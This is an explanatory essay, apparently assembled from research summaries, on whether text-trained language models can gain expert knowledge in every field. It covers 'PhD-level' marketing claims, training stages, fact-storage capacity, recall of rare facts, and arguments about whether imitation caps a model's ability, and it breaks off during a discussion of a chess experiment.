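# Can language models trained on text acquire expert-level knowledge in every field?

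## What does it mean to say that a model has PhD-level knowledge?

A large language model is a computer program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on one. Developers build these models mainly by training them to predict the next word in an enormous collection of documents, and the models absorb much of what the documents contain. Since about 2024, companies and journalists have called these models "PhD-level". Some have claimed that the models reach that level in every subject, which no human does.

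Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the best-known version of this claim when GPT-5 launched in August 2025. He told reporters that GPT-3 had felt like talking to a high school student and GPT-4 like talking to a college student, while the new model felt like "an expert in any topic, like a PhD-level expert", according to the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*. PBS's *OpenAI releases hotly anticipated GPT-5 update* reports stronger wording from the launch itself, "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything, any area you need, on demand". A month earlier, Elon Musk had said that Grok 4, his company xAI's model, was "better than PhD level in every subject, no exceptions" on academic questions. Greenhalgh (2025) quotes Musk's claim in order to object to it.

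That November, Google also claimed "PhD-level reasoning" for its model Gemini 3 Pro. *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* cites two exam scores as evidence: 91.9% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and 37.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set written by specialists in many subjects. But Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had dismissed talk of PhD-level AI as "nonsense" at a public event that same year, according to Tangermann's *CEO of DeepMind Points Out the Obvious*.

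In March 2025 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners "across most disciplines". The forecast also covered working alone for days or weeks and operating laboratory equipment, so it concerns much more than knowledge. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* works out what such a system would have to do in practice, including nearly all the remote research work of any one company in most scientific fields. It extrapolated the trends of late 2025 and gave the forecast about a 6% chance of coming true. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of the near future, describes a fictional model of late 2025 as having "PhD-level knowledge of every field".

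These claims apply "PhD-level" to different things. Altman used it to describe an expert, Google to describe reasoning, and *AI 2027* to describe knowledge. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) had already used "Ph.D.-level AI" for systems that generate new ideas, and had ranked GPT-4 below them because it could not truly innovate. A good exam result is enough to make a model PhD-level in Google's sense but hardly matters in Axios' sense.

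### How developers make a language model

The first and largest stage is pretraining. Developers gather text from the internet and other sources, remove duplicates and harmful material, and split the rest into pieces, each a word or part of a word. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. The program slightly adjusts each of the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it learns, in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. It repeats this process across trillions of pieces. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, pretraining takes weeks or months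 on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

Grammar and style help a model predict the next word, but some predictions also require facts. For example, a sentence that begins "Dijkstra published his algorithm in" (the algorithm finds the shortest route through a network, such as a road map) continues with a year. A model can give 1959 a high probability only if its parameters contain the date or something from which the date follows. Training a model to predict text therefore favors learning any fact that helps predict some document.

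A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it is given. Given an exam question, it may well produce five more, because exam papers are lists of questions. All later training is called post-training. Developers train the model further on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. The score sometimes reflects what human raters prefer, but in mathematics and programming a computer can often check the answer instead. As the newsletter Wyclif's Dust points out, text prediction rewards a model for completing "2 + 2 =" with "4" because many people have written that, while reinforcement learning rewards "4" because it is correct.

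This kind of post-training also teaches models to write out intermediate steps before answering, which is usually called thinking. Thinking takes extra computation and helps most on problems with several stages. Finally, developers connect the model to tools such as a search engine and a program that runs code.

Google pretrained Gemini 3 Pro on text, code, images, video and audio, then applied reinforcement learning with data on multi-step reasoning and proofs, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*. The article also lists web search and code execution among the model's tools. The Decoder's *Analysts say Google now leads the AI performance race with Gemini 3* reports that the model's knowledge stops at January 2025, ten months before its release. The model could use a paper from the spring of 2025 only if it found the paper through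 search or the user pasted it in.

So no leading model of 2026 comes from text prediction alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. "Text-trained" still fairly describes where most of a model's knowledge comes from, but it poorly describes how the model came to apply that knowledge to a problem.

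### What a doctorate certifies

A university awards a PhD for an original contribution to knowledge, usually on a very narrow subject, which the candidate defends before people who work on similar things. Many programmes also set exams, but passing them is not enough to earn the degree. The degree also doesn't certify command of a whole discipline. Someone with a new doctorate on shortest-route algorithms may know less about computer graphics than a good undergraduate who took the course.

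Greenhalgh replied to Musk that a PhD is a bad yardstick for content knowledge because it demonstrates commitment to the process of producing knowledge. Greenhalgh also said that language models cannot truly compete with people at that process, though in July 2025 this was an opinion, not a test result. The Conversation's *A PhD is an apprenticeship in research* (2026) makes a related point in its title. A doctorate is meant to turn a student into a researcher, and the thesis is only part of the result.

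Taken literally, then, "PhD-level knowledge of every field" is a mismatched phrase, because it describes broad knowledge in terms of a degree that is deep and narrow.

FlowingData's *PhD-level intelligence is a misnomer of AI marketing* (2025) quotes a more specific objection that the biologist Claus Wilke made in August 2025. Wilke agrees that the models are tenacious, as long as someone pays for the computation, and says that a PhD doesn't take exceptional intelligence anyway. But he argues that the models can't reason, reflect on their own thinking, or build an accurate picture of a research topic and keep revising it. Most important, he says, doctoral work happens at the edge of human knowledge, among facts that "few people have encountered or written about".

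Only the last part of Wilke's argument bears on training. Models learn best from pretraining what many documents repeat, and at the edge of a subject there may be three papers or none. But much research applies a well-documented method to a question where nobody had thought to try it, and there the scarcity of text about the question matters less. The objection would be close to decisive if research consisted mainly of knowing the right facts. Reinforcement learning also weakens it, at least where a computer can check results, because a correct answer is rewarded whether or not anyone has written it down before. Wilke's argument is therefore a strong reason not to treat exam scores as evidence of research ability, but it does not settle whether a model could acquire that ability by other means.

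### Four readings of the claim

"PhD-level knowledge" of shortest paths, the area of computer science that includes Dijkstra's algorithm, could mean any of four things.

- Passing expert exams. An examiner might ask: one recent paper proves that Dijkstra's algorithm is optimal and another proves that it is not, so how can both be right? There is a known answer. The optimality proof concerns the task of ranking all destinations by distance, and the faster algorithm finds the distances without ranking them.
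- Recalling facts reliably. Without looking anything up, give the authors, the year and the exact speed guarantee of a little-cited paper from the 1990s. One correct answer shows little here. The model has to get such things right nearly every time, and decline to answer when it doesn't have the fact.
- Doing professional work. A delivery company's route planner has become too slow. Find the cause in the company's code, fix it, and make sure that the routes are no worse than before. Some of what matters, such as which streets the drivers avoid at school time, may be in nobody's documents.
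- Doing original research. Find an algorithm faster than any now known, and prove that it works.

A model can meet one standard of PhD-level knowledge and fail another in the same subject, as a small test illustrates. *What is "PhD-Level Intelligence"?*, a September 2025 post on the blog Computational Complexity, proposed defining it as the ability to understand a well-presented research paper or talk in the field. Many doctoral programmes test this with an oral exam on a list of papers, so the blogger gave GPT-5 the two Dijkstra papers and asked it questions about them. Its answers were more technical than the blogger would have liked, but would probably have earned a pass. However, the blogger had not got real progress on open research questions from any language model, and had seen few cases where others had. The blogger concluded that models might have PhD-level expertise and still be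 unable to replace the PhD students who do the research.

That was one informal trial, and its negative findings describe the models of September 2025. A comment on the post raises a problem with the positive findings that also applies to later models. The commenter says oral exams work on people because "humans can't remember lots of stuff without understanding it". A language model has a different sort of memory, so good answers are weaker evidence that it understands. Another commenter thought GPT-5 was as insightful as any good PhD student over a 30-minute conversation, but fell short in the months of sustained work on one problem that a paper requires.

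Models can fail at plain recall while succeeding at something closer to research, so the evidence doesn't support ranking the four readings with recall near the bottom and research at the top. The Infinitesimal's *Thoughts on AI in academia* describes a researcher's trial in which, in 2 of 18 cases, models used an established method that the researcher had not thought of and that worked very well. The researcher counts these as useful and innovative, because knowing which existing method to use is often much of the work of research. But the models also made many mistakes along the way. One was a failure of recall in which they repeatedly invented an option for a command, where a graduate student would have checked the manual.

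*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* generalises from cases like this to argue against placing AI on a single scale of intelligence, since a system can combine superhuman insight with errors that few people would make, even within one domain. If that is right, we can't reject a claim of expert ability because of a silly mistake, or infer from a brilliant answer that the system is also expert at a similar task.

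### Separating knowledge from reasoning and learning

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) breaks the claim down more formally. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results. It gives each ability a weight of 10% and adapts human tests to score models on it. GPT-4 scores 27% in total and GPT-5 scores 57%.

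Four of the ten matter most for knowledge. Each is out of 10.

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Facts that most well-educated people have met | 8 | 9 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems that learned habits cannot solve | 0 | 7 |
| Long-term memory storage | Taking in new information and keeping it | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Getting at stored knowledge fluently and accurately | 4 | 4 |

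Almost all the improvement here is in reasoning. GPT-4 already had most of the general knowledge, and neither model could store anything new. Each lost what a user had told it by the next day unless other software saved the information and supplied it again. This is a serious gap for doctoral work, since a student spends years building an understanding of one problem.

On retrieval, both models earn 4 of the 6 points for fluency, the quick production of ideas and names, but none of the 4 points for avoiding hallucinations, which are confident false statements. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) reworks the same scores so that a strength cannot make up for a weakness. It replaces the ordinary average with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and then takes a root, so a single zero pulls the whole result down. GPT-5's retrieval score then falls from 40 out of 100 to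 less than 1. The ordinary average is suitable when someone wants ideas and will check them, but the geometric mean is better when they need to rely on the answers as fact.

Hendrycks and colleagues also describe two workarounds that can conceal these gaps. Developers let a model take in very long documents as a substitute for the ability to learn, and they give it a search engine as a substitute for accurate recall. The researchers regard both as crutches. The blogger at Computational Complexity set aside "knowing stuff" from the start as something we can always look up, and so would presumably be less troubled by the search engine. Both positions are reasonable, but they lead to different judgments of the same product, so anyone who claims that a model has PhD-level knowledge has to specify whether they mean the model alone or the model with its tools.

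The framework's knowledge questions cover only what an educated adult might be expected to have come across, such as naming the Big Five personality traits, so a score of 9 out of 10 is not evidence of doctoral knowledge in psychology or any other field. The researchers deliberately exclude specialised, economically valuable know-how. They score by hand, using English-language examples, and acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable. They also acknowledge that the total can mislead, since a system that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage would still have a kind of amnesia. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways of judging claims about AGI, interprets the framework as requiring parity across the whole profile. On that reading, the 2025 models fail regardless of how much they know.

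## How do facts get from text into a model, and how many can it hold?

### How many facts fit

A model can have expert knowledge of every field only if that knowledge fits into its parameters. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured a capacity of about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Most later work on the question starts from this figure.

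It is hard to measure how many facts a model stores from real text, because nobody can count the facts in the text or tell which of them follow from others. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore used a program to write short English biographies of invented people. Each person had a name, birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, nearly all chosen at random. With 67,200 possible dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 majors, 263 employers and two pronouns, there are about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ combinations, so specifying one takes log₂(2.1 × 10¹⁴), or about 47.6 bits. Because these values are random, a model can't infer them and has to store them.

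The researchers trained small models from scratch on these biographies and measured the probability each model gave to the correct values. They summed the pretraining penalty, −log *p*, over only the words that state a fact. A model that gives every correct value a probability of 1 has stored 47.6 bits about a person. If it instead gives 200 possible birth cities equal probability, but every other correct value a probability of 1, it has stored log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits fewer.

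Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters, whether deep or shallow, each stored at most slightly more than 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. The biographies of 10 million people contain about 516 million bits, including the names, so storing them at 2 bits per parameter takes a model of roughly 260 million parameters.

This result depends on how often each fact appears during training. Models stored 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, but only about 1 bit after 100. Each statement of a fact in the training text counts as one exposure, so a single pass through Wikipedia might include a thousand exposures to the capital of the United States.

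Real training text also mixes useful facts with a lot of junk, which makes the number of exposures matter far more. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, the model's capacity to store facts it had seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20, while its capacity for facts seen 1,000 times fell by a factor of only 1.3. Putting a special marker at the start of every useful passage reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one. A web address such as wikipedia.org could have the same effect in real data, because the model learns by itself which sources are worth storing.

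Varied wording also matters. If a person's biography appears 1,000 times in identical words, a model can learn to recite it and still be almost unable to answer a question about the person's birthday. If the wording varies, a little further training on questions and answers is enough for the model to use the facts. A result that a field keeps restating in lectures, textbooks and forum posts therefore has two advantages over one that appears in a single paper, because it appears in the training text more often and in more forms.

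At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits of knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined contain. They put Wikipedia at 4.5 billion words and the textbooks, after removing overlap, at less than 16 billion. However, they state only as a belief that this text contains less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which implies that the average word carries less than 0.7 bits.

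Other estimates differ widely. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random data, which they could only memorise, and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate that memorising Wikidata, the database of facts that accompanies Wikipedia, would take about 1,000 billion parameters. That is over a hundred times the 7 billion that are supposedly enough for Wikipedia and the textbooks. Training time is one likely reason for the gap. The Wikidata estimate comes from models that saw the data 50 to 200 times, and recall was still improving after 1,000 passes.

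The same 2026 paper finds that the number of random facts a model can memorise perfectly grows exponentially with the model's internal width, over the range tested. This growth can't continue indefinitely, because each parameter is stored in a fixed number of bits, but it is a reason not to treat 2 bits per parameter as a fixed limit.

Even at the low figure of 2 bits per parameter, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose 1.6 trillion parameters anyone can download, could hold about 3 trillion bits. Much of that capacity goes to grammar, code and methods of reasoning, but lack of space still seems an unlikely reason for such a model to lack a specialist fact. It is more plausible that the fact appeared too rarely in the training text, since few findings in a narrow subject appear in print 1,000 times.

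All of these measurements also count facts of a simple form, such as a person, an attribute and a value. The date of Dijkstra's paper fits that form, but an understanding of why the algorithm works doesn't. Nobody has a comparable figure for how many parameters that kind of understanding takes up.

### Why rare facts are harder

A long-tail fact is one that appears in very few documents. The most direct way to study such facts is to count how often each fact occurs in the training text and then test the model, which researchers can do only when they control the training. *From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025) did this with eight small models trained on English Wikipedia, counting a fact each time both of its parts, such as an aircraft and its manufacturer, appeared in one sentence. The models picked the right answer from a list 26 to 33% of the time for facts with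 fewer than 1,024 occurrences, and 79 to 89% of the time for more frequent facts. Larger models did better on the rare facts but had no consistent advantage on the frequent ones.

The models in that experiment have at most 432 million parameters, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the long tail a model thousands of times larger would learn. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) tested much larger models in *Predictable Confabulations*. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, which ranged from energy, with 8.6 million works in the OpenAlex catalogue, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32.

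Software checked whether each reference's title, authors, year, journal and identifier matched a real publication, and another language model judged whether the reference was relevant. The two scores were multiplied to give a quality score from 0 to 1. One of the researchers co-founded the company that makes the checking software. The other four compared its results with their own judgments on 288 references and found that it never accepted an invented reference as real, though it failed to recognize some real ones.

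For 16 models with known parameter counts, Smith and colleagues fitted this formula:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ *P* + β log₁₀ *S* + γ)

*P* is the number of parameters in billions, and *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, a proxy for how much the training text covers it. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The fitted values are α = 1.48, β = 0.46 and γ = −5.19, where γ sets the starting level. Multiplying the parameters by ten therefore adds 1.48 to *z*, while ten times as many works on a topic adds only 0.46.

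Suppose one topic is a thousand times rarer than another. Then log₁₀ *S* is lower by 3, and *z* is lower by 3 × 0.46 = 1.38. To make up for this, a model needs *k* times as many parameters, where 1.48 × log₁₀ *k* = 1.38, so *k* = 10^(1.38/1.48), or about 8.6. By the same arithmetic, ten times as much literature on a topic raises *z* about as much as doubling the model's size.

The next table gives the quality that the formula predicts for three model sizes and three of the study's topics.

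| Topic (number of works) | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy (8,631,334) | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Rural electrification (9,391) | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| School dropout prevention in rural areas (32) | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

There are about 900 times as many works on energy as on rural electrification, so a 70-billion-parameter model does about as well on rural electrification as an 8-billion-parameter model does on energy. It takes about 405 billion parameters to reach the same score on rural school dropout.

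### The signal-and-interference account

Smith and colleagues explain the formula's shape with an idea from research on how neural networks work internally. A model represents a fact as a direction in a space with many dimensions. If there are more facts than dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles to each other, so they overlap. Reading out one fact then also picks up a little interference from many others.

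Two nearly random directions in a space of *N* dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√*N*. This overlap is the level of interference, and it falls as the model grows. The signal for a fact gets stronger the more often the fact appeared in training, and the model can recall the fact if its signal exceeds the interference. A larger model therefore recalls facts whose signal was too weak for a smaller one, and more training text about a fact raises its signal above the interference in a model of any size.

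Smith and colleagues get from there to the formula by assuming that the number of usable dimensions, the strength of a signal and the frequency of a topic's facts all follow power laws. They also use Zipf's law, under which an item's frequency falls as a power of its rank. The share of facts above the threshold is then a power of *P* multiplied by a power of *S*, and taking the logarithm turns that product into the sum inside the formula. The sigmoid is a convenient way to keep the result between 0 and 1. They describe this as a motivation for the formula, not a derivation, and say that other accounts could produce the same curve.

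The formula explains 60% of the variance in quality across the 16 models and 24 topics. Model size alone explains 42%, and the amount of literature adds the other 18. Within a single developer's model family, the formula explains 74 to 94%, although two of the four families contain only three models each. The developer's training choices account for some of the rest. When neither reasons before answering, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 scores 0.32 and Alibaba's Qwen3 of the same size scores 0.05.

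Models at the bottom of the curve fill in a template. Eight of the nine political science references from the smallest Llama model were to Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with a different year each time. DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the top, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural school dropout. The researchers estimate that raising the second score to 0.90 would take about 50 trillion parameters. Calculating from the rounded slopes gives about 33 trillion, still some 20 times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

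The study is correlational, since nobody outside the companies can see the training text or change how often a topic appears in it. It is also a lenient test of specialist knowledge, because each model chooses its own ten references and will tend to list the ones it recalls most reliably. The papers that the 8-billion-parameter Llama recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations. For the 405-billion-parameter version the median was 806, which is still far more than an ordinary specialist paper collects. A researcher in the field would know many papers with 20 citations, and the scores are little help in judging whether a model knows them too.

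### Stored but not recalled

A wrong answer doesn't show whether the fact is missing from the model's parameters or the model has failed to produce it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with WikiProfile, which they built to tell these cases apart. It asks ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

In this study, a fact counts as encoded if the model can reproduce it in the context where it probably first appeared in its training data. The model is given the Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words, and has to complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. Thinking is turned off so that the model can't reason its way to the answer. The model gets eight attempts, and more than half of the gradable ones must be correct.

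The same fact counts as known only if the model can recall it without the passage. The model must again be right more than half the time on each of four questions, which cover two wordings and two directions.

The best models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 25 to 33% of them without thinking, and still failed on 11 to 12% with thinking. In Google's open Gemma 3 models, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while recall failures made up a growing share of the errors.

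The gap between rare and popular facts was mostly in recall, not encoding. Calderon and colleagues compared popular facts (the fifth from the most viewed pages) with rare ones (the fifth from the least viewed). Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a gap of 5 points. It could directly recall 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded and 63.3% of the rare ones, a gap of 21 points.

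Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on either of two tasks, but it counts as known only if the model answers all four questions correctly. A 100-word passage can also narrow down the answer, although the researchers tried to discard facts that a model could guess. A looser definition of knowledge would shrink the gap, but it might not remove the difference between popular and rare facts, since the same rules apply to both.

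Models also recall facts less reliably when a question reverses the order in which the source stated them. A model may name the Boardwalk club when asked where the band Oasis played its first gig, yet fail to name Oasis when asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. Researchers call this the reversal curse. One would expect it from next-word training, because a sentence that names the band first trains the model to predict the club from the band and not the other way round. Of the facts GPT-5 had encoded, it recalled 82.9% when the question followed the order of the source and 74% when the question reversed that order.

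Calderon and colleagues regard the reversal curse as a failure of recall, because it vanished in multiple-choice questions. When models could choose from a few bands, they did at least as well on the reversed question as on the original. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, offer evidence against the idea that a model stores a single fact that it can recall in either direction. They studied training in which a model fills in hidden words anywhere in a sentence. This can overcome the curse, but only if the training explicitly makes the model predict the first-named item. Even then, measurements inside the models suggested that they stored the two directions separately.

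The two findings are compatible. Given a list of bands, a model can recall where each one first played and pick the match, so success at multiple choice doesn't show that it has stored the link from place to band. This is a serious limitation for an expert, because much of expertise consists of going from a symptom to the disease, or from an odd result to the paper that explains it, when the textbooks are organised the other way.

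### What thinking recovers

Thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that the strongest models in WikiProfile had encoded but could not recall directly. For facts they had not encoded, it helped in only 5 to 20% of cases. Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20 points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones. For GPT-5, thinking shrank the gap between the two directions from 9 points to 2.

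Thinking before answering helps models with questions like where Oasis first played, even though there are no steps to work through. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason by switching thinking on and off in the same models. In one experiment, they replaced everything Gemini 2.5 Flash had written while thinking with the phrase "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a set of difficult factual questions still rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2%, so part of the benefit comes from extra computation before the answer. Beyond about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), more filler made the results worse.

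The rest of the benefit comes from what the model writes while thinking. It tends to list candidate answers and related facts, which make the right answer easier to reach. The researchers extracted a short list of these facts, removed any that revealed the answer, and gave the list to the model with thinking off. This restored most of the benefit. However, when the model invented a fact while thinking, its final answer was substantially more likely to be wrong.

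*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that, by default, models don't reason as well as they could when recalling facts. Reinforcement learning has mostly trained them on mathematics and code, where the useful steps are logical. When the researchers applied it to factual questions, the models got better at recalling facts they had already stored. Some of the remaining recall failures can therefore probably be fixed without adding new facts to the training text.

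### Beyond Wikipedia

A leading model has encoded nearly 95% of the rare facts in WikiProfile, while a model with 1.6 trillion parameters scores 0.43 on a rare topic in the study of scholarly references. These results are compatible because "rare" means very different things in the two studies. A fact from a seldom-viewed Wikipedia page is still on Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour when they assemble training text and which many other sites copy or paraphrase. A little-cited paper on shortest paths from the 1990s may appear in the training text once, or only as an entry in a bibliography. Near-complete encoding of Wikipedia is therefore good evidence about encyclopedic knowledge but weak evidence about the specialist literature, a limit that Calderon and colleagues acknowledge.

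Smith and colleagues didn't separate encoding from recall, so some of their low scores may also reflect facts that the models had stored but failed to recall. If failed recall were the main problem, thinking should have helped. It roughly doubled the smallest Qwen3 model's score, from 0.05 to 0.11, but lowered the scores of the two larger ones, in one case from 0.29 to 0.21. Three models are too few to settle the matter, but the results are consistent with many of these references never having been properly stored.

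Another test, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), targets obscure facts. It has 1,400 questions that can't be answered by reasoning, such as the year a small museum opened or the research area of a little-known computer scientist. Li sorted the questions into seven tiers using six models of increasing capability. The weakest model that answered a question correctly determines its tier, from the first tier for the least capable model to the sixth for the most capable. The seventh tier holds the questions that all six got wrong.

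Across 93 open models, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the overall score. In models that use only part of their parameters for each word to save computation, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number in use, which suggests that facts are spread through the whole model. Allen-Zhu and Li had found a similar result with their invented people.

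The best models correctly answered only 22 to 28% of the seventh-tier questions. This score doesn't measure the share of all rare facts they know, because Li selected questions that strong models had missed, and some correct answers will be lucky guesses. Progress is easier to see on the sixth tier, where GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 44% and the later GPT-5.5 scored 67%. The largest models are learning more rare facts, but they still missed many in mid-2026, when Li tested the newest models.

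Thinking raised scores by about 2 points on average and did not raise them on the rarest tier, as we would expect if thinking helps a model retrieve stored facts but can't supply ones it never stored. Some gains were much larger than the average. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17% on the sixth tier without thinking and 46% with it, so at least one large model had stored far more obscure facts than it recalled without thinking.

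The first version of this work had serious faults. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reran the analysis in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* and found that the code did not match the paper's description and scored small models too generously. They also found that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Li had used the results to estimate the undisclosed sizes of commercial models, and correcting the two problems cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 from nearly 10 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li replied that AI agents had produced the paper in about four days without review, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the sizes of closed models. The figures above come from a revised version with simpler scoring and a cleaner set of questions. Its size estimates are still rough, but the relation between model size and knowledge of rare facts held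 up after the corrections.

Li also asked what makes a model likely to learn a fact, and found that fame alone is a poor guide. Models recognised a well-known bridge or museum by name far more often than they knew when it opened, because thousands of texts mention the name and very few give the year. For obscure places, the name and the opening date were almost equally hard. On average, only 59% of the models recognised a computer scientist with more than 10,000 citations, but a few researchers with about 300 citations were recognised about as often because their names were attached to widely used software. Li concludes that learning a fact depends on how many documents state that fact in connection with that name. By that measure, much of what specialists know, such as when a standard method fails, is obscure even in a famous subject.

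The result that held up best under scrutiny is that, among open models of the same size, those from June 2026 knew no more of these facts than those from late 2023. Over the same period, scores on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science exam that Google cited for Gemini 3 Pro, rose by about 2 points a month for models of constant size. Developers have thus found ways to make a model of a given size much better at answering exam questions, but no comparable way to make it hold more of these rare facts.

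## Can a model learn more than its sources say?

An expert can work out things that no document states, so a model that had stored every sentence of its training text might still lack expert-level knowledge. Many critics think a model trained to predict text can't learn more than that text states. They argue that training rewards the model for matching what people wrote, so at best it will write as well as the people it learned from.

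### The argument for a ceiling

Askitas (2025), writing for economists in *Notes on a World with Generative AI*, argues that a language model can produce new sentences but not a truly new idea, because an idea that nobody has expressed "leaves no statistical trace". Askitas compares a language model to the statistical models that forecast a share price from its own past. Such a model can produce a number that has never occurred before, but the number will lie close to the line through the earlier ones. In Askitas's example, no model of past share prices could have predicted the plunge in Volkswagen's shares in September 2015, after the company admitted to cheating in emissions tests.

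The share prices held no sign of the cheating, but published text did. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University reported road tests in which two diesel cars, later identified as Volkswagens, emitted many times the legal limit. The example therefore confuses unrecorded facts with conclusions that nobody has drawn. The ceiling argument is sound for an unrecorded fact, such as the result of a measurement nobody has made. It is much weaker for a theorem, which follows from axioms found in textbooks.

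Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, turned the argument into a short proof. Suppose that *k* experts answer questions and that chance decides who answers which. Write *f*ᵢ(*y* | *x*) for the probability that expert *i* gives answer *y* to question *x*. A model with unlimited data and perfect training learns the average of the experts' probabilities:

*f*(*y* | *x*) = (1/*k*) × [*f*₁(*y* | *x*) + … + *f*ₖ(*y* | *x*)]

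If each answer to a question earns a fixed number of points, a model that perfectly imitates the experts has an expected score equal to the average of theirs. It therefore does worse than the best expert unless all of them are equally good.

Two of the proof's assumptions don't hold for real models. The first is that the model picks each answer with exactly the probability it learned, but developers can make a model favour the most likely answer. The second is that nothing in the question hints at who is answering. Real documents contain many of these hints, such as the name of a journal or the correct use of a technical term, and a model can learn to predict better answers after text that sounds expert. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of weighting might raise the ceiling, but leave the analysis to future work.

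### Predicting can be harder than writing

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, disputes an earlier step in the argument, the assumption that predicting a text takes no more ability than writing it. Suppose each line of a web page gives the product of two prime numbers followed by its factors, such as "8051, 83, 97". Whoever made the list only had to multiply 83 by 97. A model that processes the line from left to right gets 8051 first, and it can predict 83 with confidence only if it can factor 8051. When the primes are large, factoring their product is extremely hard, even though multiplying them is easy.

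Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. The scientists who wrote a results section only had to report what happened in the laboratory, but a model has to predict it. An author may have spent a day revising a paragraph, while the model gets one pass through its layers to predict each word. Even errors are harder to predict than to make. Anyone can misremember a date, but predicting which wrong date a person will give requires knowing that person well.

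Yudkowsky concludes that predicting text can require more than human ability, and this seems right, because a model can keep lowering its pretraining penalty by improving beyond that point. As several commenters under the essay pointed out, this doesn't show that any actual model will become that capable. The lowest possible penalty is a poor guide to the penalty a particular model will reach. Yudkowsky doesn't expect a GPT model to factor products of large primes either. A model that can't factor them loses very little by spreading probability over many possible answers, because lists of these products and their factors make up a tiny share of the training text, and training favours whatever lowers the average penalty most easily.

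*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a related objection to the phrase "just a next-token predictor". It argues that at the level where the phrase describes an AI, it also describes a human, whose brain predicts incoming sensations. This is a fair reason not to infer a system's limits from its training task, but it doesn't show that those limits are absent. Researchers have to test case by case whether models do better than their sources.

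### Averaging out errors

Zhang and colleagues tested this question with chess. They trained small, 50-million-parameter models on the moves of human games from the website Lichess. They trained one model only on games between players rated up to 1000, another on games between players rated up to 1300, and another up to 1500. The models received the moves as text, without a board, rules or player ratings. They then rated each model over 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. A model lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

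The models that learned from players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 1500 should take about 95% of the points against one rated 1000.

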